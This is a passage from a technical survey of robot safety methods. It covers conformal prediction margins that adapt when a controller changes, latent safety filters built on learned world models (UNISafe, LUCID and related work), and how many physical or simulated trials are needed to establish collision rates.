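The third step is a form of adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges a bound by the most that a limited disturbance could add to the score. Here the disturbance is the change of controller. Suppose that, from any starting state, changing the margin by one unit changes the largest error of the run by at most κ. If 90% of starting states gave errors below qⱼ under the old controller, the same states give errors below qⱼ plus κ times the change in margin under the new one. The next margin therefore has to satisfy

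rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ |rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|

The unknown margin appears on both sides, but if κ is below 1 the smallest solution is simple:

if qⱼ < rⱼ: rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ) / (1 + κ)

if qⱼ ≥ rⱼ: rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ − κrⱼ) / (1 − κ)

For a present margin of 2.0, the rule gives:

| Measured quantile | Next margin if κ = 0.3 | Next margin if κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| 2.4 | 2.57 | 4.00 |

The rule achieves only part of the possible reduction when the errors are smaller than expected, and it overshoots when they are larger, by a lot if κ is close to 1.

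The guarantee applies to each new controller before its first run. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of calibration data, the new controller keeps the robot safe for T seconds with probability at least 1 − α. This confidence requires a higher quantile than ordinary split conformal prediction uses. With 200 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, qⱼ is the 198th smallest score instead of the 181st. With the same α and δ, each episode needs at least 150 runs, and about 15,000 if α is lowered to 0.01.

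A separate theorem describes when the margins converge. The target is a margin r* that equals the true quantile of the errors its own controller produces. The distance to it obeys

next distance ≤ 2κ/(1 − κ) × present distance + (sampling error)/(1 − κ)

The factor 2κ/(1 − κ) is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. At κ = 0.3 it is 0.86, and sampling errors of up to C could leave the margin as far as 10C from its target. These are worst-case figures, and the limit of 1/3 comes from cases where the margin has to grow. When the margin is shrinking, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1.

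### A pendulum, a maze and a quadcopter

The researchers compared the new rule with three alternatives: no margin, a margin measured once, and a margin set equal to the latest quantile with no allowance for the next change. The first two simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum and steering a point robot through a maze of 17 round obstacles. The table gives the results of the last episode, with 100 test runs for the pendulum and 500 for the maze.

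| Margin | Pendulum: errors within margin | Pendulum: stable runs | Maze: errors within margin | Maze: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Measured once | 98% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Latest quantile | 99% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| New rule | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

The new rule made almost no difference on the pendulum, where all three margins were about 0.53. In the maze, it was the only method whose coverage reached the 90% target, but the other two margins also prevented every collision. The maze results are therefore good evidence that a margin measured once can lose its coverage, but not that this loss leads to collisions outside specially built examples. The barrier condition assumes that the whole error points towards the obstacle, which rarely happens, so a robot can stay safe even when its error exceeds the bound.

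The maze margins were also similar. The margin measured once was 2.25, and the final margin under the new rule was 2.38, 6% larger. Most runs had nearly the same largest error, so a small shortfall in the margin reduced coverage by a third.

In the third task, the new rule helped a quadcopter make progress through a corridor between columns. A large margin made the quadcopter stop whenever the filter blocked its way, and abrupt changes of speed produced effects, such as damping, that its model left out. Extra caution therefore increased the errors, as in the counterexample, though less severely. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the obstacles. The errors it made while doing so gave a margin of 0.67, and when the researchers kept this margin for all later flights, the quadcopter entered the corridor and got stuck. Under the new rule, the margin settled at a value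 that let the quadcopter fly through consistently and safely.

κ was 0.3 for the maze, but 0.8 for the pendulum and 0.6 for the quadcopter, so the convergence theorem does not cover the last two. Their margins probably settled anyway because both started well above their final values and mostly had to shrink.

### Finding the sensitivity κ

The guarantee holds only if κ is large enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive κ from Lipschitz constants for the true dynamics, the model and the controller, but the constant for the true dynamics is unknown by assumption. The constants determine how far two runs from the same starting state can drift apart when their controllers differ slightly. A small difference in position changes the commands, which increases the difference, so the bound grows exponentially with the duration of the run.

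In the simplest case, the dynamics and the error depend on the command but not directly on the state. If the command also changes by at most one unit per unit of margin, the formula becomes

κ = a e^(bT)

where a is how much the error changes per unit of command, and b is how strongly the robot's velocity responds to its position through the controller. With a = 0.1 and b = 1 per second, κ is 0.27 for a run of one second, 0.74 for two seconds and 15 for five. The convergence condition then holds only for runs shorter than 1.2 seconds.

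The maze runs lasted 12 seconds and the controller's ordinary steering gain was 0.6 per second, so the exponential factor in the Lipschitz formula is e^(0.6 × 12), or about 1,300. The error near the obstacles changes by up to about half a unit per unit of command, so the formula gives a κ in the hundreds, far above the 0.3 used in the experiment. The real sensitivity appears to be much lower. When the margin rose from 0 to 2.75, the measured quantile fell from about 2.75 to 2.25, an average change of 0.18 per unit of margin. This makes a κ of 0.3 plausible, but the Lipschitz formula does not prove it.

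Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data when the formula is too conservative. Using an estimate reduces the confidence in the guarantee by the probability that the estimate is too low. Like the Lipschitz estimates of Knuth and colleagues, the sensitivity estimate may also miss a sharp change between samples.

An engineer could avoid κ by building the new controller, running it a few hundred times and checking that the errors stay within its margin. Once the controller is fixed, calibration runs and later runs can come from the same distribution, so ordinary conformal prediction applies. But the robot has no safety guarantee during those first runs. Guaranteeing safety before the controller is tried requires the allowance for κ.

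Each change of controller requires new data. The quadcopter test used ten episodes of 300 calibration flights, each lasting 7 seconds, which would take almost six hours in the air on a physical drone. With α = 0.1, the guarantee would allow about 30 of the 300 flights in an episode to end in a violation. The maze test needed less data because its margin settled after about two episodes.

The theory also assumes that the motion is deterministic, so all randomness comes from the starting state, and that at every state some available command satisfies the barrier condition. The counterexample puts no limit on the command. On a real robot, a larger margin may require more than the motors can deliver, and the filter then has no valid command.

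### When other agents react to the robot

The same circularity arises when the robot predicts other agents. A pedestrian may stop, hurry or step aside depending on what the robot does, so a plan based on a new safety distance can change the behaviour the robot used to calculate that distance.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) had already applied the episodic update to this problem. Their margin is a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. In each episode, a car executes one plan many times, records the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions in each run, and computes a new radius with the same two formulas. Here κ measures how much a change in the radius can alter the pedestrian's path by altering the car's plan.

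In their simulation, a pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and is pushed away from the car by a force that the predictor leaves out. The force adds 0.1 m/s to the pedestrian's velocity at a distance of 3 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m, so a car that passes closer causes larger prediction errors. Here caution improves the predictions, whereas in the counterexample and the quadcopter test it made them worse. With 1,000 runs per episode, the radius and the cost of the car's plan settled after a few episodes, while coverage and safety stayed at the required level.

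The interactive method differs from the barrier method in what it assumes:

| | Barrier method | Interactive method |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The robot's own dynamics | How other agents move and react |
| Robot's own dynamics | Learned, with errors | Known exactly |
| Control during a run | Responds to the measured state | Fixed sequence of commands |
| Randomness | Starting state only | Other agents' intentions |
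| First margin | Need not be safe | Must already be safe |

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest making the first radius large enough to be safe for any plan the car might use. But a very large radius may leave the car with no plan.

Two other methods from 2025 address the same problem. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, *Interaction-aware conformal prediction for crowd navigation* also alternates between planning and calibration, but guarantees safety only once the process has converged, which may never happen. *Learning-based conformal tube MPC for safe control in interactive multi-agent systems* divides the joint states of all agents into cells and calibrates each one separately. It needs exponentially more data as the number of state variables grows, and it does not resolve the circularity.

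The value of κ is even harder to establish for people than for machines. In the pedestrian simulation, κ was sometimes above 1, where the update formulas have no theoretical support, so the researchers estimated it and treated it as a setting to tune. To estimate the pedestrian's sensitivity, they made small changes to the car's plan and simulated the pedestrian's response. On a real street, nobody can repeat an encounter with the same person in the same frame of mind. The method also assumes that pedestrians respond to a given plan the same way in every episode, but people who learn that a car always gives way may start stepping out in front of it.

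## Robots that plan in learned world models, 2025 onward

The methods so far describe a robot by a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, that it can measure after every move. Such a list is hard to write for a robot pulling a block out of a wobbly tower or sliding a fried egg onto a plate. Since 2025, several groups have instead computed safety inside a world model, which compresses camera images and other sensor data into an internal state and predicts how that state will change.

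The internal state, written z in this section, can contain a thousand numbers, most of them without any fixed physical meaning. An encoder network computes z from the latest images, and a dynamics network predicts the next z from the present one and an action. This changes the safety problem in several ways:

- The robot has no measured true state. It can compare a predicted z only with the z that its encoder computes from the next image, and the encoder may leave out something important. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the robot needs to know to choose a safe action.
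- Distances have no physical unit. A difference of 2 between two internal states could mean a harmless change in lighting or a tower about to fall, so a planner cannot keep a margin of 5 cm.
- The robot needs a learned classifier to recognise failure. An engineer can write down where a wall is, but not every way a tower can topple. A network therefore learns from labelled recordings to give each z a score ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. It may misjudge a failure unlike any in the recordings.

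### Finding the states from which failure is unavoidable

A latent safety filter is a safety filter that works on the internal state. It has to reject an action before the classifier sees a failure, because by then the tower is already falling. The filter therefore uses reachability analysis, as Fisac and colleagues did for a quadrotor, to find the states from which failure can still be avoided. In simplified form, each state has a value

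V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and V(next z) under the safest action

V is the lowest score the robot will encounter from state z onward if it always acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. Researchers use reinforcement learning inside the world model to train networks that estimate V and choose the safest action. On the robot, the filter allows a proposed action if V is above a small threshold at the predicted next state, and otherwise executes the safest action.

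Suppose an upright tower scores 1, a leaning tower scores 0.8, and a collapsed tower scores −1. If every action from the leaning tower leads to a collapse, the leaning tower has a value of −1, so the filter blocks a hard pull that would make the tower lean.

A safety filter that uses a world model works only if the model predicts the failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose world model had no data on driving into one of two forbidden areas. When the planned path entered that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on the prediction would allow the action.

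### UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions as failures

To prevent this, Seo and colleagues developed UNISafe, which counts a prediction as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it. The method has five steps:

1. Train a world model and a failure classifier on recordings that include some failures.
2. Train a separate probabilistic ensemble, like that of Chua and colleagues, to predict the next z from the present z and action. The uncertainty D is the spread of all their predictions combined minus the average spread of the individual predictions, with spread measured as entropy. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, D is zero, because that spread is aleatoric.
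3. Use conformal prediction on fresh recordings to set a threshold for D.
4. Replace the classifier's score with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(threshold − D), where κ is a positive constant. The new score is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if D is above the threshold.
5. Run the reachability analysis with this new score to get the filter and its backup controller.

In the tower example, suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the leaning tower will right itself, but with uncertainty D = 0.7. If the threshold is 0.5 and κ is 1, the predicted state scores at most −0.2. If the model is equally uncertain about every other action, the leaning tower's value is also negative, and the filter blocks the hard pull.

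The uncertainty has to depend on both the state and the action, because a world model can turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar-looking prediction. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden area. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted z looked familiar correctly classified 56% of the unsafe states.

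The threshold mattered as much. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised from 93% to 85%.

The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, as with the pedestrian detector of Contreras and colleagues. Each calibration recording gets one score, a high quantile of its uncertainties. With tolerances of 5% and 10%, for example, at least 95% of new recordings from the same distribution will have no more than 10% of their moves above the threshold. Seo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee the safety of the whole filter, so the evidence that UNISafe prevents failures comes from tests.

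### Pulling blocks from a tower

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 recordings and ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that uses the same reachability analysis but does not account for uncertainty.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
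|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and completed more tasks than the unfiltered controller, although it intervened about five times as often as LatentSafe. The method in the last row, which measures the ensemble's disagreement without removing the aleatoric part, had slightly fewer failures but ran out of time in more than a quarter of its runs.

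The classifier still mattered. When the researchers trained a filter only on successful recordings, so that every failure counted as unfamiliar, the failure rate was 28%.

The researchers then tested UNISafe on a real Franka robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower and place them on top. They trained it on 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. When a person steered the arm, UNISafe allowed careful pulls and tilts but intervened against erratic ones. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than LatentSafe did. Because all 50 sequences had ended in failure, this test couldn't measure how often UNISafe would block a safe move.

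### Predictions that return to familiar states

UNISafe depends on the ensemble's disagreement rising when the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is true of recurrent state-space models, the type of world model in the widely used Dreamer algorithms and most of the filters in this section.

When a model predicts physical quantities, its errors usually build up over a long prediction. The predictions move away from the training data, and the ensemble's disagreement grows with the error. Berger and colleagues found that a recurrent state-space model can instead drift back towards internal states that were common in its training data, so the disagreement falls even though the prediction is still wrong.

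In an invented example, z is a single number and the training data lie near zero. The networks disagree by a tenth of z's distance from zero. The robot is stuck at z = 8, but the world model predicts that z will halve at each step.

| Steps ahead | Predicted z | True z | Disagreement | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 7 |

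The disagreement at each row is a fair estimate of how unfamiliar that one step is, but it does not measure the error the prediction has already accumulated.

The researchers trained world models on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per task and a million steps per run. They added an ensemble of five networks and made 50-step predictions from 1,000 random starting states per run. They selected the starting states with the lowest and highest ensemble disagreement and compared the predicted physical state with the one the simulator reached under the same actions.

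Predictions from unfamiliar starting states moved towards familiar regions, and their disagreement shrank while the physical error remained high. By contrast, when an ensemble predicted the physical state of a similar simulated robot, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. The world model overestimated the reward when the familiar regions were also high-reward. This overlap is plausible in practice because a trained robot spends much of its time doing well.

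Berger and colleagues offer experimental results but no proof. Their comparison of how predictions move relies on two-dimensional pictures of the internal state, and they describe its results as observations rather than definitive findings.

The effect also does not necessarily defeat UNISafe. The researchers chose unfamiliar starting states where the ensemble's disagreement was already high. UNISafe checks every predicted move, and its reachability analysis keeps the lowest score along the path. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prediction at the start, and the later fall in disagreement would not cancel the alarm. A threshold of 1 would miss the prediction completely. A filter that checked only the end of the prediction, or the average disagreement, would fail much more easily.

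The problem is worse if the networks agree from the start. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2026) argues that unrecognised bias in a model makes estimates of epistemic uncertainty too low and of aleatoric uncertainty too high. UNISafe removes the aleatoric part, so it would discard some epistemic uncertainty that was counted as aleatoric because of this bias.

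### Measuring the error instead of predicting it

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a case in which the ensemble gives no warning. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's networks had all learned the same normal speed, so UNISafe's uncertainty was about the same inside the area as outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

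Their own filter uses the error that the robot observes. At each step it

1. measures the distance between the z it predicted and the z its encoder computes from the new image,
2. uses adaptive conformal inference to turn the recent errors into a radius around the next predicted z, up to a fixed maximum,
3. searches inside that radius for the state with the lowest value V, and
4. passes the proposed action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

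Suppose the predicted next state has a value V of 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and V falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in the worst direction. If recent errors give a radius of 1, the lowest value within that radius is 0.5 and the action passes. If the radius grows to 5, the lowest value is 0.1 and the backup controller takes over. V doesn't change, so the robot doesn't have to retrain anything while moving.

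The maximum radius comes from calibration recordings. The filter starts with this maximum because it has not yet observed any errors. In the experiments, the maximum was 2.0 for one task and 4.5 for another, but the two values aren't comparable because each world model has its own scale.

On the slippery area, the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. The car crashed with LatentSafe, UNISafe and a filter called ACoFi. ACoFi also adapts during operation, but by checking whether the value function is consistent with its own training target. Because that function was trained inside the wrong world model, it could pass this check and still be wrong.

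### A globe, a vase and a tomato

In a simulated manipulation task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the alternatives. The researchers then disturbed the world model, either by changing the length of its time step or by giving it images up to four steps old. Under these disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe made much less progress on the task because it repeatedly classified the robot's state as unfamiliar and triggered the backup controller, which left the arm stuck.

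The hardware task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers trained the world model on 350 successes and 150 failures. They then replayed 20 successful and 20 failed action sequences under each of three conditions, with four filters, for a total of 480 runs:

- Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter prevented many.
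- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, about 0.7 seconds at the robot's control rate, the best alternative rescued half as many throws as the new filter. UNISafe's networks mostly agreed despite the large prediction error.

The new filter took about 40 ms per step because it had to search for the worst state, while the others took 17 to 18 ms. It still ran within the 67 ms available.

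The method comes with a proof that limits how often the observed prediction error can exceed the radius, but not how often the robot fails. For a ten-second run with the settings from the tomato experiment, the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 56% of steps. The filter performed far better in the experiments than this figure suggests, so the evidence for its safety comes from them and not from the proof.

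The theorem also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break this condition by taking recovery actions absent from those recordings. The same circularity arises when a margin is measured under one controller and used by another.

Their filter also reacts to errors only after they appear, so it can warn too late, like the earlier checks on observed errors. It saved the tomato because the error grew while the dustpan was still tilting. The initial maximum radius gives some protection, but the radius can shrink during a long stretch of accurate predictions. The encoder also uses the predicted z as an input when it computes the observed z. If the images are unclear, it could repeat part of the prediction's mistake and make the error look small.

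### Planning against a learned opponent

A robot can prepare for some surprises. For example, the camera can't see how much oil is on a spatula, which may affect how an egg slides. If the training data include both oily and dry spatulas, the world model predicts a range of outcomes. A filter that averages over this range may approve an action that works with most spatulas but drops the egg with the others.

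Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, train an opponent network that changes the world model's predictions to make the robot fail. The robot's backup controller learns at the same time to stay safe against this opponent. Curi and colleagues had used a similar imaginary opponent for physical states, where an error bound limited it to plausible outcomes. Limiting distance in the model's internal state space would not keep outcomes plausible, because a nearby internal state may represent something physically impossible. Their method, LUCID, limits the opponent in two ways.

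One limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the opponent shifts a normal distribution by s without changing its standard deviation σ, the divergence is s²/(2σ²). With a limit of 1, the opponent can shift the prediction by up to 0.14 where σ is 0.1 and by up to 0.42 where σ is 0.3, so it can change the prediction most where the world model's uncertainty is already highest. The predicted standard deviation takes the place of the missing physical unit.

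The other limit requires the changed prediction to resemble the internal states in the training data. Without this limit, the opponent could produce a nonsensical state that the classifier happens to score as a failure.

Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction, using the largest value in each calibration recording. If a new run is exchangeable with those recordings, then with the chosen probability the observed transitions stay within the KL limit for the whole run. LUCID's filter still has no safety proof, because training enforces the limits only through penalties and may not find the strongest opponent or the best response to it.

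The researchers tested the limits on a simulated car that random disturbances push sideways and forwards. They knew the true dynamics, so they could compute exactly which states were unsafe in the worst case.

| Limits on the opponent | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 2% | 7% |
| Half the KL limit | 0.1% | 27% |
| Twice the KL limit | 73% | 1% |
| No familiarity limit | 76% | 0% |
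| Ordinary distance instead of KL divergence | 0.1% | 25% |

In one test, a filter built with ordinary distance missed a quarter of the unsafe states. In a second test, where the disturbance randomly reversed the steering, the same kind of filter instead classified 79% of the safe states as unsafe.

### Sliding a block and a fried egg

LUCID's next simulated task was to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The researchers randomly varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness and did not give the robot these values. They tested each filter with two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning (Dreamer) and one by imitation.

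| Filter | Dreamer: success | Dreamer: failure | Imitation: success | Imitation: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of several random predictions | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Opponent without familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

Random sampling helped little because a few samples are unlikely to include the dangerous outcomes among so many possible ones. When the opponent had no familiarity limit, every action looked hopeless and the robot never completed the task.

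LUCID also helped when the researchers held the physics constant. With the Dreamer controller, its failure rate was 18%, compared with 39% for the filter that used the average prediction. The remaining uncertainty came from the camera images, where small differences in tilt may be hard to see, and from the world model's approximations.

In a further test, the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physics settings each. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 47% to 11%, but the success rate rose only from 33% to 34%. Most of the prevented failures became unfinished tasks. This is partly due to the test, because a replayed sequence cannot adapt after the filter interrupts it.

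Seo and Bajcsy used LUCID on a physical Franka arm to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. To vary the friction, they left the spatula bare or covered it with Scotch tape or heavy-duty tape. They trained the world model on 900 demonstrations and calibrated it on 50 more. When they replayed 20 successful and 30 failed sequences on all three surfaces, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

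They also used LUCID to choose between actions instead of overriding them. A controller proposed eight sequences of 16 actions, and the robot executed the one with the best predicted outcome against the opponent. The success rate rose from 35% to 70%, with 20 attempts per method. If the method made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least this large about 3% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but more attempts would help confirm it.

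LUCID does not solve the slippery-car problem. The opponent can only exaggerate outcomes that the world model has learned to predict, and these don't include slipping if every training run took place on a normal floor. Cao and Bansal's filter can react to such a change once the change has caused an error. The two approaches could complement each other, but Seo and Bajcsy did not compare or combine them.

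### When safe and dangerous situations look the same

A filter can also fail by rejecting safe actions, and better uncertainty estimates may not help. If the encoder gives the same z to a clear path and a blocked one, the filter can't distinguish them, so it must reject driving down both to avoid every collision.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this effect. They group recorded moves with similar internal states and similar actions into cells, and label each move as safe or hazardous. The overlap is the share of safe moves that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous move. Suppose 1,000 safe moves and 100 hazardous ones fall into three cells:

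| Cell | Safe moves | Hazardous moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 1 |
| C | 200 | 99 |

The overlap is 50%, because cells B and C contain 500 of the 1,000 safe moves. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe moves if it is to refuse every hazardous one. This is because it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazardous move, along with all the safe moves in that cell. If the filter could accept one hazardous move in 100, it would refuse only cell C, which contains 20% of the safe moves.

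The researchers used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal and a randomly placed block appears only in the camera images. In the first design, the filter uses the ordinary world model's internal state. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and gives the filter a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

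For each design, Mootz and colleagues trained a classifier and used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it would accept at most 2% of hazardous moves. The classifier can accept some moves and refuse others within the same cell, so its refusal rate can be lower than the overlap.

| Filter uses | Overlap | Safe moves refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
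|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | – | 72% | 48% |
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

The separate encoder prevented most contacts while letting the ball reach as many goals as it did without a filter. It still allowed more contacts than the other two designs, which stopped the ball before it reached a goal or touched anything in more than 60% of runs.

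A test on 600 pairs of scenes showed the reason for the difference. The scenes in each pair were identical except for the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model never distinguished the two, because the encoder had discarded the block even though it was in the images. The filter on the separate encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

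All three filters accepted about 2% of hazardous moves overall, as intended, but the filter that used the ordinary world model accepted 15% of those caused by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because it accepted far fewer of those caused by walls, whose position it could infer from the ball's coordinates. Calibrating the threshold cannot reveal this because it controls only the overall rate, just as a bound calibrated across all floors can fail on wet ones.

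The separate training may not have caused the whole improvement, because the separate encoder also had a different network architecture and learned to predict braking time as well as hazards. Some refusals also have causes other than the encoder, since a classifier that received the block's exact position from the simulator still refused 26% of safe moves, more than the classifier on the separate encoder. The overlap also depends on how many groups the internal states are divided into. With 200 groups instead of 100, it fell to 37% for the separate encoder and to between 78% and 86% for the other two designs.

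Besides the overlap theorem, this work offers the strongest guarantee of any filter in this section. If the robot starts in a state from which braking works, the calibrated filter keeps it in such a state for one more step with at least 98% probability. The proof requires deterministic motion, a backup controller that always works from such states, and new hazards that are exchangeable with the calibration hazards. In the simulation, braking met the second condition in all 2,500 runs that the researchers checked. The third is harder to meet because the calibration hazards came from random pushes, whereas a planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal. Mootz and colleagues leave planned actions, other world models and physical robots for future work.

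## What trials on simulated and physical robots can establish

So far, few of the methods have run on a physical robot, and many comparisons between them use 10 to 100 simulated runs. That many runs can reveal a large difference between two planners, but can't show that collisions are rare.

### What a count of safe runs proves

LUCCa finished all 30 runs without a collision on three of its four original maps. If its true collision rate on one of them were 9.5% per run, it would still have a 5% chance of 30 clean runs in a row, because 0.905³⁰ is 0.05. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only rates above 9.5%. For n clean runs, the limit is

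1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. The table gives the number of runs needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the collision rate | Runs needed with no collision | Runs needed with one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A drone could complete 299 flights of 25 seconds in about two hours of flying, so a laboratory could test a collision limit of 1% of flights. But at that rate, a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would collide about once a day.

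These figures assume that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions in which the robot will later be used. Suppose a drone flies six randomly chosen routes five times each, and every repeat of a route ends the same way. The 30 flights then provide only as much information as six, and six flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

Comparisons between planners have a similar problem. CP-SLS-MPC succeeded in eight of ten quadcopter runs, compared with four of ten for the planner without margins. If 12 of the 20 runs were bound to succeed regardless of the planner, dividing the runs randomly between the two planners would give CP-SLS-MPC eight or more of those successes 8% of the time. With twice as many runs and the same success rates, this would fall to about 1%.

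A simulator can supply the missing runs. UNISafe had an estimated failure rate of 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points, over 1,000 simulated attempts at the block task. But this precision applies only to the simulated arm, and more runs do not make a simulator more realistic.

### Correct predictions and safe motion

Researchers can test coverage with far fewer runs, because they can check a prediction at every step. Five minutes of driving at 20 measurements a second gives 6,000 prediction errors. But if a skid affects the errors for a second, the 20 from that second give little more information than one, and the five minutes may contain only about 300 independent errors.

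Good coverage is also different from safe motion. In the maze test of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a margin that covered the errors in only 67% of runs still prevented every collision. A region with 90% coverage can allow collisions if it fails mainly when the robot is next to a wall.

A coverage test on ordinary driving can also miss errors that a planner exploits. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road vehicle whose model sometimes wrongly predicted a sideways drift at low speed. When an obstacle blocked the way ahead, the planner could choose a path that relied on this drift. The researchers added a penalty on sideways slip to make the error harder to exploit.

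### Two physical trials of calibrated warnings

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, used calibrated warnings to redirect a real quadcopter. One of the researchers watched 100 flights in a photorealistic simulation of the test room and stopped 52 of them as unsafe, for example because the quadcopter was flying through a ladder. For each new state, the warning system computes

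score = squared distance to the nearest flagged state − squared distance to the nearest safe state

and gives a warning if the score is at or below a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the flagged states. For an allowed miss rate of 9.6%, it is the 48th smallest of their 52 scores.

This guarantee limits missed warnings because Feldman and colleagues calibrate on failures. Those of UNISafe and of Contreras and colleagues, which are calibrated on ordinary behaviour, limit only false alarms. Since 52% of the original flights were unsafe, at most about 5% of all flights should become unsafe without a warning. The total failure rate is that low only if the quadcopter always recovers after a warning.

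To recover, the quadcopter follows the nearest recorded safe flight as soon as its planned path enters the suspected unsafe region. In a separate simulation with obstacles that the planner had no information about, this reduced collisions from 52% to 14%. Constraining the planner to avoid the region reduced them only to 32%, because the collisions moved to the corners of the obstacles. The new behaviour produced failures that the calibration data did not represent, which is also the problem with measuring a margin under one controller and using it with another.

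The 14% collision rate comes from seven collisions in 50 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 27%. In larger tests of 500 runs per setting, the collision rate was close to the allowed miss rate multiplied by the original failure rate.

The researchers then flew the modified controller on the real quadcopter, five times on each of six routes. It avoided some of the behaviour that the labeller had flagged, such as flying under the ladder. However, the measured danger occasionally exceeded the warning threshold, which did not happen in the matching simulations. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the low-level flight controller and errors in the state estimate may be responsible. They tested the original controller only in simulation, so the real flights do not show how much the warnings helped. Thirty flights are also too few to confirm the 5% target, which would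 take 59 perfect flights.

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot slow down when it was likely to lose track of its position. The robot located itself using SLAM, which builds a map from sensor data while estimating the robot's position in it. SLAM could fail when the robot moved fast, so a neural network predicted whether it would fail two steps ahead, and the controller added a conformal error bound to this prediction. If the sum was at least 0.8, the controller reduced its speed setting by 20%. Otherwise it usually raised the setting by 10%, within fixed limits.

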